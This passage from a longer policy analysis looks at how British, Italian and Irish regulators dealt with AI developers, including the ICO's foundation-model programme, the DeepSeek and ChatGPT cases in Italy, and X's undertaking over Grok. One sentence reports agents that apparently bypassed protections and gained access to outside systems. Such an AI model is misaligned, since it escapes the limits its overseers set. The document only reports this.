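In January 2024 the ICO began consulting on how data protection law applies to generative AI. It received more than 200 responses. That December Stephen Almond (2024), then the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*. Developers train their models on huge collections of material, much of it from the web and some of it about people who have never used a chatbot.

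In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

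The ICO paused its work with the eleventh company, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. This makes the result of ten out of ten less impressive, because a company that worries the ICO enough to be investigated leaves the programme and isn't counted in its results.

According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for training on personal data, be open about it, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The three types of changes announced in October differ in how much an outsider can check.

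| Type of change | What the company has to do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer information | Explain how and why it uses personal data in training | Whether the explanation exists, but not whether it is accurate |
| Stronger rights | Give people a workable way to object or to ask about their data | Whether a request gets an answer, but not what happens inside the model |
| Tougher assessment of safeguards | Examine the risks and show that the safeguards reduce them | Very little, because the law does not require companies to publish their assessments |

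Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes a change that Anthropic has made and one that Apple has promised. Anthropic's privacy policy for people who do not use its products now explains the separate purposes for which the company processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple has said it will add details about its purposes, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude some data. These will go in its privacy documents and in its legitimate interests assessment, in which it argues that its reasons for using people's data outweigh their interest in privacy.

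Both examples concern documents. Anthropic's policy is public, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one. Apple's assessment is an internal record, and describing a filter in it does not improve the filter. Writing the description could still help, because someone at Apple has to find out what the filter does and may discover that it does too little.

Amazon, Google and the other companies may have made deeper changes, but the announcement described all ten as companies that "have made, or committed to make" changes. That description would be accurate even if nine of them had so far only promised changes.

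The ICO says it is monitoring the companies' progress and has warned that it would intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm". Breaking one of these promises carries no penalty of its own, unlike breaking an undertaking to Australia's eSafety. The ICO would have to show that the company had broken data protection law, as it would if the company had promised nothing. A published promise might make that easier, because a company would struggle to claim it didn't know about a problem it had agreed to fix.

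Monitoring will also be harder than in the cookie campaign, in which the ICO could test each website from outside. An official can read a new privacy policy in an afternoon, but needs access to a developer's filters and training data to check whether the filters remove medical records.

### What the ICO did not obtain

The hardest problem is personal data that a model has already absorbed. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts it is still unclear how someone can have their details removed from a trained model. This matters because attackers can sometimes make a model reproduce parts of its training data. Poireault reports that the ICO is concerned this material could include email signatures and passwords.

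The ICO concedes that current training practices "present technical challenges when it comes to complying" with the law. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO is discussing the problem with the government because a solution will need ministers and industry as well as regulators.

The ICO obtained promises from the companies to improve explanations, procedures and assessments, but it took the conflict between training and the law to ministers. The deterrence formula predicts roughly this division between what the companies agreed to and what they did not. G, the gain from carrying on as before, is small for a vague privacy policy, because replacing it takes a few weeks of lawyers' time. For a model trained on unlawfully collected data, G could be the value of the whole model.

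A fine might not have worked any better, because companies can't use a technique that nobody has invented. The ICO could in principle have ordered the companies to stop using the models until they complied. That would have made some of the country's most popular software unavailable, and Ayres and Braithwaite's example of a television regulator illustrates how seldom an agency uses such a drastic power.

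### Snap's revised risk assessment

The ICO had come closer to such an order three years earlier. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI to its paying British subscribers in February 2023 and to all its British users in April. Snapchat had about 21 million monthly users in the UK, many of them teenagers. On 6 October the ICO said in a preliminary enforcement notice that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's risks to privacy, particularly for children aged 13 to 17. If the ICO had confirmed the notice, Snap might have had to stop processing British users' data for My AI until it produced a proper assessment.

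Snap revised the assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a final notice or a fine. The ICO said the new assessment complied with the law and that Snap had shown it had put appropriate safeguards in place. Almond called the investigation a "warning shot" for the industry.

The clearest change was to Snap's risk assessment for My AI. The chatbot stayed available throughout, and the legal question was whether Snap had examined the risks properly, so a better assessment was enough to settle it. The ICO's reference to safeguards suggests that the revision also made the product somewhat safer. But Snap wrote the assessment itself, and parents could compare the chatbot's behaviour before and after the notice only if they had tested it themselves.

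The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was less satisfied than the ICO. In January 2025 it referred a complaint about Snap to the Department of Justice, citing alleged risks and harms to young users from My AI. The FTC was applying a different law and did not publish its evidence, so the referral does not prove the ICO wrong. But it shows that a chatbot with an acceptable risk assessment can still worry a regulator that looks at its effects on children.

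Snap probably cooperated because the ICO had already drafted an order to suspend its chatbot, My AI, which would have been far worse for the company than rewriting the assessment. Snap's response is therefore evidence that a soft measure can work when the regulator is ready to impose a serious sanction if it fails.

### Audits of recruitment tools

The ICO put much less pressure on companies that sell AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. With their consent, it audited several of them between August 2023 and May 2024, and it published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. Others guessed a candidate's gender and ethnicity, often from little more than a name. Some collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely without the candidates' knowledge.

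The auditors made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The recommendations included changes to the tools, such as checking them for bias and collecting less data, and to paperwork, such as risk assessments and contracts that set out who is responsible for what.

The 100 per cent acceptance rate is weak evidence that companies changed their practices. A company that invites auditors in is unlikely to reject their advice in writing, and accepting a recommendation takes no effort until someone has to carry it out. The ICO reported how many recommendations companies accepted, but not how many they completed. Maass and colleagues, by contrast, counted only the faults that German website owners had fixed.

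The ICO also did not name the companies in its report. A rejected applicant therefore can't tell whether the ICO criticised the tool that screened her, and an employer choosing between products can't use the report to avoid the worst ones. Anonymity probably helped the ICO persuade companies to take part, and the auditors saw problems that no outsider could have found. A later audit could keep that access by counting completed recommendations without naming the companies.

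### Face scans for leisure centre staff

Serco Leisure runs leisure centres, many of them for local councils. It had staff clock in and out with facial recognition or fingerprint scans and did not clearly offer an alternative such as a card. In February 2024 the ICO ordered the company and several associated trusts to stop using the scans. The order covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites and gave the organisations three months to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep.

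The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) names two companies as targets of enforcement over biometric technology, Serco Leisure and Clearview. The ICO fined Clearview but not Serco Leisure. Serco Leisure said it would comply, but complained that the ICO had known about the scanners for some years before acting.

This order required the company to change how it treated its staff every working day. Staff knew whether they still had to have their faces scanned and could complain to the ICO or a union if they did, though they couldn't see whether the company had deleted the stored scans. The order was also easier to obey than most, because a card reader does nearly the same job. A company whose business depends on facial recognition would have had more reason to fight the order, as Clearview fought its own.

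Other employers seem to have noticed the order. In April 2024 the Guardian reported that Virgin Active and other leisure operators were removing or reviewing similar systems. Many gyms had presumably believed that the scanners were lawful, so they learned something new from the order, unlike the paper mills, which already knew the limits that applied to them. The order also named a company in their industry and briefly described a practice they could recognise. The newspaper's examples don't show how many employers kept their scanners.

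### Eighteen million users

The ICO's main argument for engagement is that it reaches many people quickly. In January 2026 the ICO said that its work had led Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to change their generative AI products. It estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and said that all of them would benefit.

This figure is the number of people who use any AI product, including people who use nothing made by those three companies. It excludes people who avoid AI but whose old posts and photographs may be in the training data. It measures how many people a change might reach, not how much better off any of them are.

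The ICO still has good reason to engage with foundation model developers. Many products run on a small number of these models, as DIGIT points out, so a change by one developer can reach the customers of hundreds of other businesses. Suppliers of cookie banners similarly gave the ICO a way to reach many websites at once. Engagement can also be faster than litigation. The Snap case ended less than eight months after the preliminary notice, while the dispute over Clearview's fine lasted more than three years.

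Meta's case was even faster. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts. The next month, the campaign group Open Rights Group (2024) objected that the pause was not legally binding and that Meta could resume whenever it liked. Meta resumed in September, after simplifying the objection form and giving users longer to fill it in. The ICO said it had not approved the plan.

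The campaigners were right that the pause would not last, but users did gain a clear way to opt out. techUK's *Statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on Generative AI training* (2024) cited the opt-out and welcomed the result as proof that "detailed and constructive engagement" works. The opt-out was a change to the product that any user could verify by looking for the form. How much it protected people depends on how many used it, because Meta could train on the posts of everyone who did not.

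LinkedIn, the professional networking site, similarly suspended training on British users' data in September 2024 after the ICO raised concerns. In *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, the law firm RPC said it expected training to restart after further talks, possibly in an altered form. LinkedIn began training on British users' data in November 2025, with a setting that let them opt out.

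It is harder to say whether the ICO caused these changes. It said Meta had paused at its request, but Open Rights Group credited complaints in the EU and the intervention of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta there. Both accounts are probably partly true, since the British and European laws are nearly the same and a global company often prefers a single solution for both. The ICO also seems to have had some separate influence, perhaps by allowing Meta to resume sooner than the regulator's supporters would have liked. Meta resumed its plan in Britain in the autumn of 2024 but waited until the spring of 2025 in the EU.

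It is also unclear whether the British regulator caused the changes at the ten developers. Anthropic, for example, might have rewritten its privacy policy anyway, because regulators in several countries were pressing the developers to explain their training data better during those two years, and new AI laws were taking effect.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the only independent measure that overlaps with the programme. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored lower on it at the end of 2025 than in 2024, although the ICO had begun supervising them by then. This is weak evidence against the programme, because the index had become much stricter, most of its questions have nothing to do with personal data, and the companies had ten more months to improve before the ICO announced its results.

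Researchers could run a better test without the ICO's help. Web archives hold old privacy policies, as well as the old cookie banners that Dimova and colleagues studied. A researcher could score policies from before and after 2025, both for the ten supervised companies and for developers outside the programme, such as Mistral and Midjourney. If the supervised companies improved much more, the ICO would deserve some of the credit. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups differ in size and risk, and it would cover only what companies say about their data.

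The ICO also has a reason to present engagement favourably. According to the ICO (2026), two government ministers asked it in January 2026 for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation" that would build on earlier commitments to help the economy grow. The ICO replied that May. A list of ten cooperative companies suits that request better than ten fines would. The list may still be accurate, but this incentive is a reason to want the details.

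### Voluntary monitoring of AI agents

The ICO has since extended the same approach to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and gained access to outside systems. It also asked developers and deployers for evidence of how they manage such risks.

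On 24 November Meta launched an agent called Muse in Britain. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO said it had explained Meta's legal duties to the company before the launch, above all the duty to let people understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the ICO can examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops.

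OpenAI made a similar agreement for its "dots", assistants that can read a user's email and act without being asked. According to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*, the ICO announced the agreement on 2 December in almost the same words. Neither announcement gives a reporting schedule or defines what would count as a problem.

These schemes have one clear advantage over the earlier cases, which is that the ICO spoke to Meta and OpenAI before they launched their agents. It began asking about Snap's risk assessment when millions of people could already use the chatbot. Regular reports could also raise p, the perceived chance of a sanction, because a company that hands over its users' complaints can expect the ICO to notice a pattern in them. This works only if the reports are frank. Meta and OpenAI can leave the voluntary schemes, but they have some reason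 to keep cooperating because the ICO can issue a formal notice demanding information.

The ICO refused to release its correspondence with Meta about Muse under freedom of information law, according to a report by the trade site PPC Land that KBY Technologies cites, so outsiders may learn very little. PPC Land also expects the ICO to publish formal guidance on agents in spring 2027, when both products will have been available in Britain for several months.

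## Commitments, blocks and fines for chatbots in Italy

AI companies face no penalty for breaking their promises to the ICO, but three chatbot companies can be fined for breaking promises they made to the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been much harsher with chatbots, blocking several and fining the companies behind them. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek dealt with both authorities in 2025, so its case allows the most direct comparison, although the authorities asked it for very different things.

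### DeepSeek's warning notice

Chatbots sometimes present invented information as fact, which the industry calls hallucination. AGCM accused DeepSeek of breaking the law by not warning users clearly enough about this risk, rather than by offering a chatbot that hallucinated. A line below the text box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and answers about medicine, law or money carried a similar notice. Both appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

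AGCM opened the case on 2 April 2025 and tried to notify DeepSeek, but received no reply. It then published the notice in its weekly bulletin on 16 June, according to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which sets out the company's commitments. DeepSeek asked to see the case file in late August, offered commitments in September, attended a hearing, and submitted its final revisions on 21 November.

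AGCM (2025) accepted the offer on 16 December and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. The company promised to:

- show a permanent notice in Italian, below the input box and on the sign-up page, telling users to check every answer because it may contain inaccuracies
- add an Italian warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- translate its terms of use and show the Italian version to anyone connecting from Italy
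- train its staff in Italian consumer law
- reduce the number of hallucinations its models produce.

DeepSeek had 90 days, until mid-March 2026, to do all this, and 120 days from receiving the decision to report back. The commitments have no end date. If the company breaks them, it faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. AGCM would only have to prove that DeepSeek had not done what it promised, not that the old notice was unlawful.

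The notices and the translation are cheap. If they cost €50,000, the deterrence formula implies that a company would comply if it saw more than a 0.5 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine. Reducing hallucinations costs far more, but DeepSeek wants a more accurate chatbot anyway, just as the face-analysis companies wanted more accurate software.

The promise to reduce hallucinations is also the hardest to enforce, because it includes no starting figure or target. DeepSeek said it would filter its training data more carefully, train its models on specially written questions and answers, and let them look up current information. But its document describes several of these measures as already in place, including a button that lets users switch on web search. AGCM praised this promise as going beyond what the case required. It could have made the promise testable by asking for the models'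 results on the same few hundred Italian questions before and after the changes.

### What DeepSeek shows now

There is some independent evidence that DeepSeek changed the notice. In early January 2026, more than two months before the deadline, the South China Morning Post found a longer warning on the Italian version of the website than on the English one, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). It did not report on the sign-up page or the warnings on medical and legal answers. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the newspaper that interface changes were relatively easy but technical improvements were "harder to guarantee".

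On 30 April AGCM announced the outcome of all three chatbot cases. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) said that the companies had added permanent disclaimers below their chat windows. It did not say how AGCM knew this, or whether DeepSeek had filed its compliance report, which could have been due as early as mid-April. It is unclear whether DeepSeek ever filed one. AGCM publishes its decisions and the companies' commitments in full, so it could easily publish the compliance reports too.

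DeepSeek has to update the Italian translation of its terms every time it changes the English version, so it could meet the translation deadline and later break its promise through neglect. The English version of its *Terms of Use* (2026) is dated 27 March 2026, after that deadline.

A company that settles with one Italian authority may still have to satisfy another. AGCom, which regulates communications, told AGCM that DeepSeek was in effect a search engine and fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. AGCM disagreed. Its staff had typed "Ciao, come stai?" (hello, how are you?) into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned links to a song of that name by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were. AGCom has reserved the right to act on the same evidence.

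### Mistral and Nova AI

Mistral, a French company, responded more quickly. AGCM opened its case on 3 June 2025, and Mistral offered commitments eight weeks later. AGCM (2026) accepted them on 17 February. By then, Mistral had done everything it had promised except translate its whole website, which it had four more months to do. Its chatbot, Le Chat, now shows Italian users a warning that it can make mistakes and that they should check its answers.

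Mistral cooperated but denied wrongdoing. It argued that Italian consumer law had not applied to Le Chat until 29 May 2025, when it began promoting the service in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad. AGCM did not have to settle this argument because it closed the case without finding an infringement. Both sides avoided a long dispute, but other companies still don't know whether Italian consumer law applies to a chatbot that is available in Italy but not promoted there.

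The third company, Scaleup of Turkey, runs Nova AI, an app that gives access to several other companies' chatbots. As well as adding warnings, Scaleup agreed to make clear that the app passes on the chatbots' answers without combining or processing them. This disclosure may be the most useful to customers of all the changes in the three cases, because someone deciding whether to pay for Nova AI needs to know what it adds.

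The settlements may also influence companies that AGCM never investigated. The DeepSeek decision does not directly bind other providers, as the legal network GALA notes, but it shows that AGCM regards a permanent banner in the user's own language as a potentially effective warning, and other companies could add one quickly.

### Whether users heed the warning

AGCM called the new notices effective because of their wording, language, typeface, colour and links to the terms of use, but it did not test them on users. Neither the DeepSeek nor the Mistral decision cites evidence about how many people read such notices or check an answer because of them.

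The notice will probably have a small effect. It is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check, and people tend to stop noticing a line that is always there. Mistral argued that people already know chatbots hallucinate. If so, most users learn nothing new from the notice, whereas the letters to German website owners worked largely because the owners learned something new from them. The warning on medical and legal answers is more promising because users see it less often, and they see it when a mistake could hurt them.

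A company could easily test whether the new notice changes what users do by showing it to a randomly chosen half of its Italian users for a month, then comparing how often each half switched on web search, opened a source or asked the chatbot to check itself. AGCM could have required such a test as part of the compliance report. The settlements are good evidence that binding commitments can change what a chatbot displays, but without a test they are not good evidence that users are any less likely to be misled.

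### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The Garante's dealings with OpenAI began after a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It had also begun asking users about their age, which is a weak check because anyone can lie.

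The block almost certainly caused these changes, because they matched the Garante's conditions and OpenAI made them within a month, while its service was down. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is critical of the regulators' record on fines, also credits the block with the changes. It argues too that wider pressure from European regulators led OpenAI to set up a European presence. This second claim is less certain, because OpenAI says it created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the block.

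OpenAI earned little in Italy at the time. When the Garante later fined the company €15 million, OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. The bigger risk to the company was probably that other countries would follow Italy. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened their own investigations that spring, and in April their joint European board set up a task force on ChatGPT. A block in one medium-sized country can therefore threaten much more than a company's sales there, at least when that country's regulator is the first to act.

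The Garante told OpenAI to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May 2023, and later accused it of never doing so. By that date ChatGPT had been back in Italy for more than two weeks, and OpenAI was no longer losing users by delaying. No court has decided whether the accusation is true. If it is, regulators should make sure that the most important conditions are met before a service returns.

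### The €15 million fine

The Garante's fine came much later. In January 2024 it notified OpenAI of the alleged violations, and on 2 November it decided on the fine. Garante (2024) traces the case back to press reports about the bug in March 2023, 19 months earlier. The Garante found that OpenAI had:

- not reported the data breach to it
- trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data
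- not properly explained to people how it used their data
- launched ChatGPT without a system to check users' ages
- not run the campaign ordered in 2023.

It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

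The appeal suspended the campaign automatically. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine as well, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court in Rome annulled the entire decision and released OpenAI from the guarantee, so OpenAI never paid the fine.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerns which country's regulator had the power to act, not whether OpenAI broke the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act against it. In February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base. The Garante sent the Irish regulator its file on the violations it considered ongoing but kept those it considered finished. The judge held that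 the Garante should have handed over everything, because it had not yet made a final decision.

Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations. The legal analysis *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because Ireland had no connection with OpenAI's conduct at the time. If that is right, a company can launch a product unlawfully, open an office in the EU while regulators are investigating, and escape every fine that is still pending. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, which gives some support to the more pessimistic view. The Garante could still appeal, and the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

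It is hard to connect the fine with any change to ChatGPT. The fine was for conduct from the launch period, OpenAI had made its main privacy changes 18 months earlier, and the Garante's only new order was for a campaign that OpenAI never had to start. The fine may still have worried other companies, as fines on American paper mills did. But those companies will also have heard that it was annulled, within days of a court in Luxembourg striking down a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon. That court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Companies that see such results will discount a fine by the chance that it is overturned on appeal.

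### Replika's age check

The Garante had blocked a chatbot before the ChatGPT case. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika was supposed to be for adults but had no way to check users' ages.

Luka then added an age check. In 2025, two years after the block, the Garante fined the company €5 million and reported that the check was still deficient in several respects. A regulator that recorded only whether an age check existed would have counted the change as a success.

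The fine was partly for the state of the service on the day of the block, so it came too late to cause Luka's first attempt at an age check. It is unclear whether the fine led to a better one. The Garante has also fined Character.AI, another service that lets people talk to invented characters, €158,000 for failings in how it handled data, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. That is about 1 per cent of the fine on OpenAI.

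### DeepSeek's partial exit

DeepSeek's first dealings with an Italian regulator went very differently from its later negotiations with AGCM. On 28 January 2025, days after its R1 model became famous, the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to answer.

DeepSeek answered the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The app was still available in other EU countries, as ThePrint reported at the time, so the Garante's letter almost certainly caused its removal in Italy. This was the fastest response in any of the Italian cases, but DeepSeek withdrew the app without fixing it.

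The withdrawal was also incomplete. On 30 January the Garante found that Italians could still use DeepSeek through its website. It ruled that the company was plainly offering a service to people in Italy and that EU law therefore applied. It listed violations including a privacy policy available only in English and the failure to appoint a representative in the EU. It ordered the company to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and warned that failure to comply could lead to fines and criminal penalties.

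The Garante's order did not keep DeepSeek's website out of Italy, although Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. AGCM's file describes the web version as accessible from Italy, and AGCM's staff typed questions into it on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order. It is unclear whether the Garante has penalised the company for the site remaining accessible.

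Italy therefore had two incompatible policies towards the same website. The Garante had told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and a chatbot cannot answer people without handling their data. AGCM then negotiated the wording of the warning shown to Italian users. In January 2025 DeepSeek denied any plan to enter the Italian market, but by the end of the year it had agreed to build an Italian version, its first for a single country. The Italian version will make it harder for the company to argue that it does not offer a service there.

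DeepSeek probably treated the two authorities differently because AGCM's demand was easier to meet. AGCM asked for a few sentences in Italian. To satisfy the Garante, the company would have had to identify a legal basis for each use of personal data and deal with its storage of data in China, which could have been expensive or impossible. DeepSeek has no offices outside China, so both authorities would have struggled to collect a fine. It agreed to AGCM's demand, perhaps because it wants to do business in Europe, but denied that the Garante's applied to it. DeepSeek is also among the ten developers on the ICO's list in Britain, but the ICO has not said what the company promised or whether it has done it.

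### Speed, substance and durability

Each period in the table runs from the regulator's first formal step to the first change that a regulator recorded or that people outside the company could see.

| Case | Measure | Time to first change | What changed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Block by the Garante | About 4 weeks | Clearer privacy information, a way to refuse training, questions about age | OpenAI allegedly skipped a campaign due after the block ended |
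| ChatGPT, 2024 | €15 million fine by the Garante | No clear change | Nothing that is easy to link to the fine | The court annulled it after 16 months |
| Replika, 2023 | Block by the Garante, fine in 2025 | Unclear | An age check | The Garante found the check deficient in 2025 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Questions, then a block, by the Garante | 1 day | The app left Italian stores | The website still worked in December 2025 |
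| DeepSeek, April 2025 | Binding commitments to AGCM | About 9 months | A longer warning in Italian | The promises have no end date |
| Mistral, 2025 | Binding commitments to AGCM | About 6 months at most | A permanent warning and Italian terms | The promises are binding |

Blocks were faster mainly because they made delay harmful to the company. OpenAI lost Italian users every day until it met the Garante's conditions. DeepSeek lost nothing from months of delay, because it could keep its old English notice while it ignored AGCM's first letter and then negotiated. AGCM could shorten such talks by offering better terms to companies that settle early.

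The block on ChatGPT also achieved more than the commitments did. It led to a form that lets people keep their data out of training, a choice they did not have before, whereas the commitments led to warnings that people should be more careful. But the Garante and AGCM enforce different laws, and a consumer authority worried about misleading information would naturally ask for better information, so the comparison does not show that AGCM would have obtained more by blocking a chatbot.

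AGCM's method has an advantage over a block in making changes last. A block loses most of its force when the service returns, unless the regulator is willing to impose it again, and the Replika case shows how poor a company's changes can be two years later. AGCM's commitments remain enforceable indefinitely, with a penalty already attached. This advantage is still theoretical, because DeepSeek's deadline passed only in March 2026 and AGCM has published no check of its own that would reveal a lapse. The penalty's effect on a company like DeepSeek also depends on how much Italy could collect.

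The Rome judgment makes fines by national regulators less of a threat to chatbot companies with a base elsewhere in the EU, but it does less to reduce the threat of blocks. The GDPR still lets any national regulator take urgent measures to protect people in its own country for up to three months, even when another country's regulator is in charge. ADVANT Nctm stresses that this power is exceptional, but three months is about three times as long as OpenAI took to get ChatGPT back online.

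## X's undertaking over Grok and the later dispute about sexualised images

DeepSeek's commitments in Italy have no end date, but they mostly concern what its chatbot tells users about errors. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, gave an undertaking in Ireland in 2024 that was also permanent but even narrower. It promised to delete one set of data collected for training Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into X. The Irish regulator has since taken up three more disputes with X about Grok, and the undertaking settled none of them.

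### Twelve weeks of posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for X under the GDPR, so it acts for users across the EU. In 2024 X was training Grok on those users' public posts. In early August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court, using for the first time a power to ask a judge to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC told the court that it had asked X to stop the training or postpone the next version of Grok, and that X had refused, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*.

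The DPC asked the judge to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of X users' personal data to develop any of the company's AI systems. X called such an order "draconian" and said it would prevent the company from carrying out essential functions in Europe.

On 8 August X made a much smaller commitment, agreeing to stop training Grok on European users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and promised to delete the data, and the judge struck out the case with the DPC's consent.

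The dates refer to when X processed the posts, not when people wrote them. They seem to reflect X's delay in giving users a way to refuse. The Data Protection Commission (2024) quotes the judge, Leonie Reynolds, as remarking that X did not introduce extra protections until months after the processing began, and did not extend them to all users immediately. Silicon UK's *Privacy Group Files GDPR Complaints Over X AI Data Plans* reports that users could not object until several weeks after X had started collecting the data.

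The undertaking did not stop X from training Grok on posts it processed after 1 August, or settle whether X could lawfully train on people's posts without their consent. X maintained that it had complied with the GDPR throughout, and the court never had to decide the question. The announced terms did not address models that X or xAI had already trained. Reynolds thought the data was being used to train an early version of Grok, and deleting a dataset does not remove what a model has learned from it.

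Nobody outside X could easily verify the deletion. X's barrister told the court that the company had already deleted the data and that no further order was necessary. The DPC has powers to inspect a company's systems, but neither its announcement nor the newspaper's account of the hearing mentions an inspection. X could be held in contempt of court for breaking its undertaking to the court, but only if someone discovered the breach. Contempt is a more serious threat than any that AI developers faced for breaking their promises to the British regulator.

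The court application almost certainly led X to give the undertaking, since X had refused the DPC's requests and then gave way within days. In the deterrence formula, the application raised both p, the chance of a sanction, and S, its size. X then offered the part of the DPC's demand that was probably easiest for it to give up. Twelve weeks of data is a small loss for a company that can keep collecting posts, whereas the order the DPC sought could have stopped X from training on European posts altogether.

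### Why critics called it narrow

The privacy group noyb filed nine complaints against X while the case was under way. Its chairman, Max Schrems, said the DPC "seems to take action around the edges", according to Neowin's *NOYB hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices*. He had not seen the court documents, which were not public. He understood from the hearing that the DPC was concerned with X's safeguards and lack of cooperation, and did not question whether the training was legal. noyb argued that X had to ask users for consent, so a better opt-out would not have been enough.

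Schrems may have been slightly unfair about the DPC's case, because The Irish Times reports that the DPC did accuse X of breaking the GDPR in how it trained Grok. But his description fits the result, since the DPC ended the case without ruling on the accusation.

Some lawyers later described the undertaking as much broader than it was. Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* states that X agreed to permanently stop processing European users' data to train Grok, and Pinsent Masons gives a similar account. Italy's competition authority makes this kind of misunderstanding less likely by publishing companies' commitments in full.

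On the day the case ended, the DPC asked the board of European data protection regulators for an opinion on using personal data to train AI models, which the board issued that December. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). By early December 2026, 20 months later, it had apparently not announced a decision. X had given its undertaking in a few days and made it permanent in a month, partly because nobody had to decide whether the training was lawful.

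### "Undress her"

X's undertaking covered Grok's training data, so it did not apply to the next dispute, which was about the images Grok produced. In late 2025, X users discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to remove the clothes, and Grok would publish the altered picture on X. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures reported in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of children.

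X had received at least one warning sign from a regulator. According to IT-Online, the European Commission sent it questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, some of them prompted by antisemitic posts the chatbot had published that summer. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

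The table lists what the main authorities did in early 2026 and what X changed. Japan's government also asked X for improvements.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened | Power behind the action |
|---|---|---|---|
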